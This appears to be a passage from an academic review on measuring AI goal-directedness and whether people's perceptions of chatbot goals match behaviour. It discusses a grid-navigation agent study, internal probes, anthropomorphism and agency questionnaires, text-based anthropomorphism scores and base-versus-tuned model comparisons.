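*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) claims only that there may be no fact about which of several nearly equivalent attributions is true, and researchers can still rule out others. If a study of perceived goal-directedness tests only whether people can distinguish a mouse that pursues food from one that doesn't, it doesn't need to settle whether the mouse wants cheese or cheddar.

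### Fixing the goal, comparing systems and combining measures

An experimenter can choose one goal, one environment and one boundary around the system before collecting any data. The choice is still hers, but she can't adjust it afterwards to create a gap between ratings and behaviour. Goal-directedness can be relative to these choices and still be a matter of fact, just as an object's speed depends on the frame of reference but has only one correct value in a given frame.

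This does not explain why she should choose that frame, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. The raters might also have a different outcome in mind, so the question they answer has to name the same outcome as the test.

Comparing systems avoids the need for an absolute scale. If both systems face the same task under the same assumptions, many arbitrary choices affect them equally. But the grain of the goal can still change which system comes out ahead. Imagine two mice that each face many left-or-right choices, with cheddar on one side in half of them and brie on one side in the other half. Mouse A always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when the cheese is brie. Mouse B goes to either cheese 80% of the time. Applying the MEG formula to each goal gives these scores:

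| Goal | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Get cheddar | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Get any cheese | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Someone who judged mouse A to be more goal-directed would be right if the goal is defined as getting cheddar, but wrong if it is defined as getting cheese. An experimenter could repeat the comparison with a few reasonable definitions of the goal and trust the result most if the order stays the same.

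An experimenter could also require several measures to agree. If MEG, the capability-adjusted score and tests of persistence all rank two systems in the same order, a quirk of one formula is unlikely to explain the result. But all three could rest on the same wrong assumption about what the goal is. The measures can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because a clumsy agent that does its best should score low on MEG and high on the capability-adjusted score.

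Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. These precautions largely meet those conditions, but they don't refute the philosophical conclusion.

### An agent and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move one step at a time through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text. It tried each of 300 grids ten times, and the grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The main measure was the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route.

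Accuracy fell as the grids became larger and more crowded. This could reflect a lack of ability, so the researchers also changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, and the estimated effects were small, which makes it more plausible that the model was responding to the position of the goal and not to a habit such as preferring to move right.

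They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The agent's accuracy was 97.2%, so these mistaken moves made up only about 2% of all its moves. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a chance level, since some wrong moves on a small grid lead towards the key anyway.

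In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat the route as a single two-way choice, the MEG formula gives a score of about 0.06 nats for the goal of collecting the key. This is well below the maximum of 0.69, but it is still positive, even though the agent was never given that goal.

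Someone watching the agent detour to the key would naturally conclude that it wanted the key, but the only objective in its instructions was to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the assigned goal. The prompt may also have caused the detours. Even when the grid had no door, it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Removing this explanation, or marking the key with a meaningless symbol, would help separate the two possible causes.

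If the agent goes for the key because it misread an instruction, it may have been trying to reach the goal square and treating the key as a step on the way. If it goes for the key because of an association with games, the key might attract it whatever its task is. An observer who sees only the route can't tell these apart. Experimenters could learn more by making the detour longer, because an agent that takes many extra steps to get a useless key provides better evidence of a separate goal than one that picks it up without a detour.

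### Reading maps and plans from inside the model

Looking inside the model may not settle what its goal is. Researchers look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the contents of a square, from the model's internal activity.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the model's "cognitive map" of the grid. The better of their two types of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. The maps were blurry, with walls often missing, but even on the largest grids the probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. A move that is wrong on the real grid might be correct on the model's inaccurate map, and on average 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather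 than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is useful evidence that behaviour alone couldn't provide, but the agent's moves fit the decoded map less well than they fit the real grid. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, the moves should fit it at least as well as the real grid. The researchers suggest the gap comes from forcing a blurry map to give one position each for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the fit above that of the real grid, but it also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

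A second set of probes tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. The strongest probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time using the model's activity from before it wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Using the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. So the model's activity contains some information about later moves as well as the next one.

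None of this proves that the model uses the map or the plan. To test that, Arghal and colleagues copied in internal activity from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different place. If the copied information guided the choice of move, the move should have changed. When they copied activity at a single layer (one of the model's processing stages), the move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers always changed the move, but that replaces so much of the model's activity that it doesn't identify the map as the cause. The information may be spread across many layers, or the probes may have found something that accompanies the decision without influencing it.

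*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions an internal state should meet to count as a belief, including that the system typically uses it to help generate its output. By that standard, finding a map inside a model isn't enough to show that the model has a belief. Probes also detect only what researchers train them to detect. The map probes had categories for the agent, goal, walls and open squares but none for a key, so they can't show whether the model represented the key as something to collect.

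Rajcic and Søgaard have more general doubts about probes. They criticise work such as Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which defines behaviour as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions (ones that reward only a few outcomes). According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the approach involves training classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activity. They object that two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system. If a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow, a probe would detect "yellow" but not "cheese".

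An experiment offered in support of the first objection used up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify each network's task from its weights did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every model. It is weaker evidence against the probes in the grid study, which read the activity of a single model while it was working.

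### What a realist and an interpretationist could each conclude

A realist about goals holds that a goal is a state inside the system that helps to cause its behaviour. An interpretationist holds that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism doesn't require any particular internal state to correspond to a goal, because patterns in a system's overall behaviour can be enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

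Suppose a warmer style raises people's ratings of how determined a chatbot is to merge a set of spreadsheets, while its behaviour stays the same. A realist can conclude that the style changed people's impressions without changing the behavioural evidence for the goal. To conclude that people were wrong about the goal, she would need evidence about the model's internal processes and evidence that they affect its behaviour. A goal could be present without showing up in the test, for instance because the files were too easy to merge.

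An interpretationist thinks there is no hidden fact for the raters to have missed, but he can still say that they made bad predictions. If the warmer style leads people to expect that the chatbot will keep working after the third file fails, and it stops, their interpretation has failed by his standard. One failure wouldn't be decisive, because he is interested in the system's behaviour as a whole. He would want predictions about many situations in which different interpretations lead to different predictions. For him, asking people what a chatbot will do next is a more direct test than asking how purposeful it seems.

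In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had desires, whether or not they really do. Experimenters can use this term without deciding whether models have real desires. A claim about quasi-desires is enough for a study of whether people's impressions match behaviour.

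The agent's behavior toward the key shows how the two views differ in practice. Assuming that the agent wants the key helps somewhat in predicting which of two equally short routes it takes, because it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The assumption predicts badly on the grids without a door, where the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs. An interpretationist might therefore credit the agent with a weak preference for keys and call an observer who saw a firm goal mistaken. A realist would first want to know whether anything inside the model represents the key as a target, which the experiments so far haven't tested.

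## Do existing anthropomorphism and agency questionnaires measure perceived goals?

The best-known questionnaires about how people see chatbots and robots were designed for other purposes, and none produces answers comparable with the behavioural tests above. To be comparable, an answer must concern one system and one outcome, such as whether a particular chatbot will get a particular set of spreadsheets merged, and the system's behaviour must be able to prove it wrong. Some questionnaires include items about goals, but their total scores combine these with items about emotion, conversation or general ability.

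### Questionnaires about humanlikeness

Part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a common tool in robotics research, measures anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things, by asking people to rate how natural, conscious, lifelike or machine-like a system seems. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, used it to test whether GPT-4 seems less like a person when people see ten of its answers to a question at once instead of one. They found no statistically significant differences, but with 19 participants the sample may have been too small to detect any. Even a clear difference would have revealed little about whether people thought GPT-4 had goals. People can expect a program that seems entirely machine-like to keep running until it finishes a task, yet not expect this of a chatbot they find natural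 and lifelike.

Before showing any answers, Swoopes and colleagues gave the same participants the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which measures how readily a person credits non-human things in general with minds. According to *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023), the IDAQ has 30 questions about animals, natural things and devices. Fifteen ask about mental qualities (for example, "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?"), and the other fifteen ask about practical traits to disguise the purpose. Only the mental questions count, and they are fairly consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of .82, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

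An IDAQ score describes the rater and doesn't depend on which chatbot she is about to see, so it can't show that one system seems more purposeful than another. It may help explain why two people disagree about the same system, and Swoopes and colleagues used it in roughly this way, as a background measure.

Doyle and colleagues built the Partner Modelling Questionnaire (PMQ) to measure how people see speech interfaces such as Siri and Alexa as conversation partners. They asked 21 people to talk to Siri, Alexa and a human researcher, then write down pairs of opposite words that captured the differences. After adding words from existing questionnaires and discarding those that worked poorly, they had 18 pairs. Nine concern competence and dependability ("reliable–uncertain"), six concern human-likeness ("warm–cold", "empathetic–apathetic"), and three concern flexibility ("spontaneous–predetermined").

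When the questionnaire was validated in a new sample of 232 people, its three-part structure met or came close to the usual standards of fit. Total scores correlated at .66 over twelve weeks and .77 over the next four, so people's impressions were fairly stable. Competence ratings also correlated at .76 with an established measure of how accurate a speech system seems. The flexibility items were the weakest part, with an alpha of only .47 in the sample of 232.

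The PMQ does not measure perceived goals, because no item concerns what the system is trying to bring about. Some items would also cause problems in an experiment on persona style. If an experimenter rewrites a chatbot's replies to sound warmer, people should rate it as warmer. Those ratings would confirm that the rewriting worked, but a higher human-likeness score would not be evidence that the chatbot seemed more purposeful.

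Doyle and colleagues also compared the PMQ with the IDAQ. They hypothesized that the two would be positively correlated but found no significant correlation, although their introduction lists this result among those they had predicted. With 116 people, a correlation has to reach about .18 to be significant, so the two may still be weakly correlated. Even so, measuring someone's general tendency to see minds in things can't replace asking them about the specific system.

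### Questionnaires about agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner's 2007 survey of how people perceive minds comes closer to measuring perceived goals. As Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) recount in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people rated the mental capacities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The ratings varied along two dimensions, agency (abilities such as planning and acting) and experience (sensations and feelings). They placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about level with a dead person on experience. The distinction is useful for studying chatbots because someone may think a chatbot plans without thinking it feels anything.

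Ladak and colleagues adapted the survey for current AI systems. They asked 975 people in the United States to rate entities from a list of 26 on a scale from 0 to 100. One of their two agency items was "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" The other was about self-control. A rock averaged 4 and an adult human 94. Averages for the AI systems ranged from 22 for a robotic puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy.

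The item about plans and goals is the most relevant so far, but it concerns what an entity *can* do rather than how fully it uses its capabilities. A rater could truthfully say that a chatbot can work towards goals and still expect it to give up at the first unreadable file.

The second problem is that Ladak and colleagues averaged the goal-pursuit item with the item about self-control to get the agency score. Cicero's agency score was not significantly different from a toddler's. Toddlers can pursue a goal with great determination and very little self-control, so the average may hide a high rating for goal pursuit.

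Finally, people rated the systems from a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. The description of AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks on its own, included the phrase "achieve complex goals", while ChatGPT's covered conversation, answering questions and providing information. People rated AgentGPT higher on agency, but they may only have been repeating what they had just read. This doesn't matter much for a survey of public opinion, but it would matter for an experiment on whether people can judge a system from its behaviour.

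Letting people see a chatbot's replies may not solve this. Ladak and colleagues mention a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three brief prompts. Obstacles and distractions are unlikely to come up in three short exchanges, so fluency probably raised the ratings more than any sign of persistence did.

The Perceived Agency Scale, which Trafton and colleagues published in 2024, asks about goals most directly. The HRI Scale Database's entry for the *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale*, part of a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, lists its items. Four of them concern goals or wanting: the entity "acts with purpose", "has goals", "can create new goals" and "wanted to perform these actions". Nine others concern things such as communicating with people, showing emotions, adapting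 to different situations and performing many types of tasks. (There is also a fourteenth item, "has a face", to check that people are paying attention.)

Any fluent chatbot would do well on several of the nine. It can communicate with people, its replies can express emotion, and it can write a poem, a recipe and a tax summary in one sitting. An invented example shows what this could do to a total score. Suppose people rate the eager chatbot and the terse agent on every item from 1 to 7, and the experimenter takes a simple average:

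| | Eager chatbot | Terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the four goal items | 4 | 6 |
| Average on the nine other items | 6 | 3 |
| Average on all thirteen | 5.4 | 3.9 |

These raters correctly noticed that the agent pursues its goal more than the chatbot does, but the chatbot's total score is much higher. An experimenter who reported only the total would conclude that the chatbot's style had misled the raters.

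A researcher could use just the four goal items, but they don't name a goal. One rater who agrees that a chatbot "has goals" may be thinking of merging the spreadsheets, another of being helpful, and a third of keeping the user talking. A test with unreadable files could disprove only the first rater's belief.

The scale's definition of agency also differs from goal-directedness. Under this definition, people perceive agency when they can assume that an entity's own thoughts and feelings drive its actions more than its surroundings do. An agent that merges files in response to a prompt, and changes its method because a file failed to open, is responding to its surroundings at every step. Someone could reasonably rate it low on agency and still expect it to finish the job.

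The HRI Scale Database gives the scale full marks on a checklist of 13 steps in developing a questionnaire, including tests of reliability and validity. The checklist records whether the developers reported these steps, but not how strong the results were. Even a valid measure of perceived agency in robots and other characters may not be a good measure of whether people expect a particular chatbot to reach a particular outcome.

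In the InStance test (Marchesi et al., 2019), people see pictures of a humanoid robot in an everyday situation and move a slider between a mechanical and a mental description of what it is doing. A version for the spreadsheet agent might use "The program's retry limit was set to five" and "The program was determined to open the file". This format comes closer to measuring whether people interpret behaviour in terms of goals. Because everyone judges the same behaviour, their answers depend less on how capable the system seems.

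But both descriptions can be true. The agent may have a retry limit and also be pursuing the merge, just as a person may be hungry and have low blood sugar. The test is named after Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett judges that stance by whether it predicts behavior successfully, and preferring one description over another doesn't show what someone predicts.

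### What people mean when they agree

Even when an item names the right goal, agreement with it is ambiguous. Someone who agrees that a chatbot "wants to finish the merge" may believe that something inside it resembles human wanting, or may mean that it will probably keep going. She may be using "wants" as a convenient phrase, as people do when they say a printer doesn't want to work today. She might also have had no opinion until she read the item.

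People's behaviour towards computers doesn't settle the matter either. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), a paper on anthropomorphic language, cites Nass and Moon's research on how people apply social habits to computers, such as attributing a personality to one, even when they know it isn't human. A user who says "please" to a chatbot or calls it stubborn may therefore hold no false belief about it.

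High ratings can be similarly ambiguous. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people rated a corporation far above every AI system on agency. People naturally say that a company plans to enter a new market, and many of them probably don't think the company has a mind in addition to those of its employees. They would still use that description to make predictions, for instance that the company will look for another supplier if the first one fails.

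A rating out of seven can't distinguish someone who means the statement as a prediction from someone who means it as a figure of speech. Asking them to bet on the number of retries might, because the first person should expect more retries and be willing to bet on them, while the second needn't expect anything in particular.

### Ratings of planning in a translation tool

Discriminant validity is the extent to which a measure is distinct from things it is not meant to measure, such as liking or trust. It is a concern for every rating of perceived goals because a person with a good overall impression of a system may rate it highly on everything.

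In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people what looked like the output of TransLingo, a prototype translation tool. It appeared to translate English passages into Chinese and back, so that English speakers could compare the result with the original. The interface was plain text, with no avatar, voice or persona.

The participants then rated the tool's intelligence, its agency and how much they trusted it to translate well. Mao and colleagues call the agency measure agency-oriented anthropomorphism. One of its four items was how well TransLingo could "plan and choose the best translation options available". Another was how smart it seemed, which is hard to tell apart from intelligence. Their definition of perceived intelligence, taken from earlier work, includes appearing goal-directed, but none of the four intelligence items mentions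 goals.

In the statistical model, perceived intelligence predicted the agency rating with a standardised coefficient (beta) of .650. For each standard deviation increase in a person's intelligence rating, the model predicts an agency rating .65 of a standard deviation higher. Because intelligence was the only predictor of agency in the model, squaring the coefficient shows that the two ratings share about 42% of their variation. People gave both ratings in the same survey, so the coefficient doesn't show that seeming intelligent causes a tool to seem like an agent.

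Agency and trust were harder to separate. Mao and colleagues used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between two questionnaires with correlations inside each of them:

$$\mathrm{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{AT}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{TT}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{AT}$ is the average correlation between an agency item and a trust item, $\bar r_{AA}$ is the average between two agency items, and $\bar r_{TT}$ is the average between two trust items. Suppose $\bar r_{AA}$ is .64, $\bar r_{TT}$ is .81, and $\bar r_{AT}$ is .63. The ratio is then .63 / .72, or about .88. At a ratio of 1, an agency item would be as closely related to a trust item as to another agency item, and there would be little reason to treat the two questionnaires as different measures.

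The ratio for agency and trust in the study was .871, which is below the common cutoff of .90 but above the stricter cutoff of .85. Mao and colleagues also tested a model in which agency and trust were perfectly correlated, and it fitted significantly worse. They conclude that the two are distinct but closely related, which is fair, although ruling out a perfect correlation is a weak test of distinctness.

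Some of the overlap between agency and trust may come from the questionnaires. Mao and colleagues adapted both sets of items from the same earlier study of self-driving cars, and people answered both on a scale from 0 to 10, while they rated intelligence from 1 to 7. People who tend to use one end of a scale would therefore give more similar ratings for agency and trust.

Another reason not to read too much into the ratio is that everyone in a given condition saw the same output, so most of the variation came from differences between people. If generous people give high marks for both agency and trust, the two ratings will be correlated even if one system seems purposeful but untrustworthy and another seems trustworthy but purposeless. To test whether people distinguish goals from trust when they compare systems, an experimenter would need to collect ratings of many systems and correlate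 their average agency and trust scores.

Some participants saw paraphrases that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw versions that a researcher had revised to restore content from the original. With simple stories, people who saw the revised versions rated the translation tool about one point higher on agency out of ten. They apparently inferred an ability to plan from the quality of the output, even though a human had made the improvements and no translation system had planned anything.

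Mao and colleagues used only two simple stories and two difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius, and the difficult passages produced no significant difference. They also collected data for the two kinds of output in different periods between 2023 and 2025, when people's familiarity with AI was changing. But if the effect is real, a polished chatbot could receive a higher agency rating than a base model simply because it writes better answers.

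### Agency without intentions

An older study found a different kind of mismatch. Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, wanted language models to contribute more actively to creative work. They divided agency in conversation into four features, following the psychologist Albert Bandura:

- Intentionality is stating a preference, such as wanting a blue chair.
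- Motivation is giving reasons for the preference.
- Self-efficacy is holding on to it after the other person argues against it.
- Self-regulation is adjusting it or proposing a compromise.

Thirteen interior designers discussed the design of a chair with different versions of GPT-3, now a very old model, and made 231 comparisons between pairs of versions. The researchers' preferred version had a prompt with example conversations rich in all four features. The designers rated it higher in agency than the alternatives. But when they compared it with a version that had only written instructions, or one that had randomly chosen examples, they saw no significant difference in intentionality, though they rated it higher in motivation and self-efficacy.

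So the system seemed to have more agency, but not clearly stronger intentions. The designers may have been responding to how well it argued and how firmly it held its position. A system can do both in conversation without taking any other action to get the chair it says it wants.

The study can't establish that intentionality stayed the same across versions. A classifier scored each version's simulated conversations for intentionality from 0 to 2, giving the preferred version 1.90 and the other two 1.81 and 1.62. If every version stated a preference nearly every time, the designers had little difference to notice.

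Sharma and colleagues' feature of self-efficacy resembles persistence, and their data suggest that it is rarely observable in ordinary conversation. Before building the chatbots, they collected conversations between human designers and had annotators label each designer's contribution to 454 excerpts, for a total of 908 labels. In 770 cases, the annotators couldn't judge self-efficacy, usually because the designer had stated no preference or nobody had challenged it. Someone who watches a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may likewise see no evidence about its persistence, in which case any rating she gives must be based on something else.

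### What text measures record

Automatic measures of text avoid the trouble of recruiting people. AnthroScore, the measure that Cheng and colleagues developed, estimates how far a sentence presents something as human. The program removes the name of the thing from the sentence, and a language model then estimates which words might fill the gap. The score is

$$A = \ln \frac{P(\text{human pronouns})}{P(\text{non-human pronouns})}$$

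where the human pronouns are words such as "he" and "she", and the non-human ones are words such as "it". Suppose the gap in "___ refused to open the file" has a 10% chance of being "he" or "she" and a 5% chance of being "it". The score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences about technical systems, mostly from research abstracts, the average was −3.28, which makes "it" and its relatives about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

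To validate AnthroScore, two of the researchers marked which of 400 sentences contained anthropomorphism, without seeing the scores. They agreed closely after two rounds, and the sentences they marked were more likely to have above-average scores. This is good evidence that AnthroScore detects anthropomorphic wording, but it doesn't show what ordinary readers believe after reading a sentence or what the writer believed. Cheng and colleagues claim only that such language may lead readers to anthropomorphise.

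Two descriptions can also sound equally human but imply opposite things about an agent's goals. "The agent gave up after one attempt" and "The agent kept trying until it succeeded" both describe a machine in terms we use for people. We have no reason to expect a measure of how human a description sounds to score the second higher, but a reader would expect very different behavior from the two agents.

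Like AnthroScore, HumT uses a language model's probabilities, but it scores how humanlike the tone of a text is. It suits a chatbot's own replies better because AnthroScore needs a sentence that mentions the system. HumT and AnthroBench, a test that counts humanlike behaviours in chatbots' messages, both score the reply, not how the reader perceives it. These tools are useful for confirming that a change of persona style changed the agency cues. Using them to measure perceived goals would assume that cues produce beliefs, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

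### Asking people to predict

A better instrument would name one goal and ask people what the system will do in situations where pursuing that goal would change its behavior. The Perceived Agency Scale has two items somewhat like this, in which people imagine the entity acting in a local play or hosting a dinner party and judge how well it would do. But these scenarios are hypothetical, so the judgments can't be checked against what the entity actually does, and success would depend mostly on general ability.

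Here is an invented version for the spreadsheet task. Raters first read a transcript of the system merging the opening files, which stops before anything goes wrong. They learn that its task is to merge twelve spreadsheets so that an accountant can file a tax return. Then they give a probability from 0% to 100% for each of the following:

1. **Blocked.** The next file won't open in the usual way, though another method would work. How likely is the system to try a different method before it stops?
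2. **Distracted.** Halfway through, the user asks an unrelated question about holiday dates. How likely is the system to return to the merge after answering, without a reminder?
3. **Goal no longer matters.** Halfway through, a message arrives saying that the accountant has already filed the return. How likely is the system to keep merging files without asking whether it should?

The third item distinguishes a goal from a habit, as the devaluation test does for rats. Someone who thinks the system has the accountant's tax return as its goal should rate the first two items high and the third low. Someone who thinks it runs through its steps regardless might rate all three high. On a questionnaire about determination, these two people could give the system the same rating.

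The experimenter puts each system through the same situations many times and compares the forecasts with what happens. Suppose the terse agent tries a different method in 80% of runs. A standard way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is the forecast and *f* is the share of runs in which the event happens, the score is

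$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.17 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.41. The best possible score here is 0.16, for a forecast of exactly 80%. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

An accuracy score on its own wouldn't show whether a rater's forecasts are too high for every system or put the systems in the wrong order. It helps to look at the forecasts for each system too. These invented figures show a rater whom style has misled:

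| | Eager chatbot: forecast | Eager chatbot: observed | Terse agent: forecast | Terse agent: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a different method when blocked | 70% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Returns to the task after a distraction | 80% | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Carries on when the goal no longer matters | 20% | 5% | 70% | 10% |

The rater expects the chatbot to act as if it has a goal and the agent to act like a script. In fact, the chatbot usually stops regardless of what happens, while the agent continues if there is a reason to and otherwise stops. Because forecasts and behaviour are on the same scale, the experimenter can calculate that the rater overestimated the chatbot's chance of trying another method by 60 percentage points. She couldn't calculate an error like this from a rating of 6 out of 7 for "has goals".

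The method's most serious weakness is that people can predict an agent's behavior well without attributing a goal to it. A programmer who knows that the agent's software allows five attempts may predict its retries perfectly while thinking of it as just a loop. Perceived goal-directedness as defined here includes what people *expect* a system to do, so this isn't a problem for a study of it, though it would be for a realist about goals, who wants to know whether people believe that something inside the system represents the merged file.

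Raters' beliefs about the chatbot's ability can also affect their answers. A rater may give a low forecast on the first item because she doubts that the chatbot could find another method. The experimenter could show the chatbot using that method in a separate transcript, or also ask raters whether it could open the file if that were its only task.

The wording of the items may prompt people to think about a system's goals when they otherwise might not have. People who read that a system's task is to merge spreadsheets know what goal to look for, and a question about obstacles can lead them to expect obstacles. The method therefore measures how people judge a goal when asked about it, but it can't show how often they see goals spontaneously. It also doesn't work well for goals that nobody assigned. An experimenter could ask whether a chatbot will try to prolong a conversation, and check, but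 it would be harder to say which outcome would count as success.

Three situations are also a small sample of what a system might do. Someone could be wrong about all of them and right about most others, so a proper version would need many tasks and obstacles, with repeated runs of each system. The results would apply only to the model versions tested, since an update could change how often a system retries. Many people find probabilities awkward and may answer 50% when they don't know. Asking which of two systems is more likely to try another method would be easier, but the answers would no longer be on a common scale. Paying people for accurate forecasts would give them a reason to report what they expect rather than what sounds polite.

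Nobody has validated these three items. Doyle and colleagues cite a review of research on speech interfaces in which researchers had written their own questionnaires for 38 of the 40 studies that used them, which makes results difficult to compare. An experimenter could reduce this problem by using the new items alongside established ones, such as "has goals" from the Perceived Agency Scale. If people who agree that a chatbot has goals also forecast more persistence than other people do, their agreement reflects an expectation that can be tested against the chatbot's behaviour. If their forecasts are the same as everyone else's, they probably don't mean "has goals" literally, or they mean a goal other than the one in the test.

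## What can be learned by comparing a base model with its preference-tuned version?

A base model and the chatbot built from it share an architecture and the same initial training to predict text. If the two behave differently under the same conditions, the later training must be the cause. Comparing chatbots from rival companies doesn't support this inference, because they also differ in size, data and design.

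Giving both models the same request isn't enough, though, because the base model may not answer it. It may add questions of its own, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that it may also repeat the request or supply background. Raters would find the tuned model more purposeful, but mainly because it was the only one that replied. The behavioural test would fail too, because a model that never opens a file never reaches the unreadable one, so its score would show only that it didn't follow the instruction.

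### Getting a base model to hold a conversation

Lin and colleagues found a repair that leaves the model itself unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example exchanges in front of the user's question, and the base model continues the pattern by writing an answer. The whole addition is 1,011 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write). GPT-4 then scored the replies from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta:

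| Version | Helpful | Clear | Engaging | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.09 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.65 | 200 |
| Official chat version | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.70 | 247 |

When prompted with URIAL, Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, outscored its official tuned version on every quality measured. So most of the incoherence can be fixed without further training.

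Lin and colleagues wrote their examples to resemble ChatGPT's replies. Each ordinary answer restates the question in an engaging way, lists its points and closes with a friendly summary. Replacing plain examples with these raised the engagement score from 3.23 to 4.65 with no change to the model. An experimenter who prompts the base model with URIAL would therefore give it much of the persona style she wanted to trace to tuning, and might then find no difference in ratings. Plain examples add less of that style but produce short, less helpful replies. She could test both sets of examples on both models to see how much of any gap depends on the prompt.

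Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a more general reason for using several prompts. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Example dialogues in a prompt also pick out a character. If this is right, a base model has no neutral personality to uncover, and each result describes the base model under a particular prompt.

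The examples must not reveal the behaviour under test either. If one shows an assistant recovering from a file error, the base model may copy the recovery. But the spreadsheet task needs some examples of tool use, and Lin and colleagues warn that interactive agents may still require tuning. For small base models, the behavioural comparison may have to use only simple text tasks.

To control for any remaining differences in coherence and length, a separate group of raters could score the transcripts for coherence alone, and the experimenter could pair base and tuned transcripts with similar scores and lengths. But if the base model stays on topic in three transcripts out of ten and the tuned model in nine, matching compares the base model's best transcripts with nearly everything the tuned model wrote. It also risks removing evidence about goal-directedness, because abandoning a task makes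 a transcript less coherent. It would be safer to match only on the part before the obstacle appears, and then count every outcome after that point.

The comparison should also correct for ability, which can be done with the capability-adjusted score from Blocksworld. Suppose the base model converts an unreadable file in 40% of runs when that is its only task, but in 20% of runs during the merge. For the tuned model, the rates are 90% and 45%. The tuned model converts the file more than twice as often during the merge, but both models succeed half as often there as when conversion is their only task. In this example, tuning has made the model more capable, or better at showing what it can do, without making it more goal-directed.

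### Checkpoints between the base model and the chatbot

Developers usually put a base model through several kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Preference tuning comes next, and many developers then add reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Comparing the base model with the finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these stages, although only preference tuning trains the model on approval. If the demonstrations are full of "I'd be happy to help", imitating them could raise the number of agency cues before preference tuning begins.

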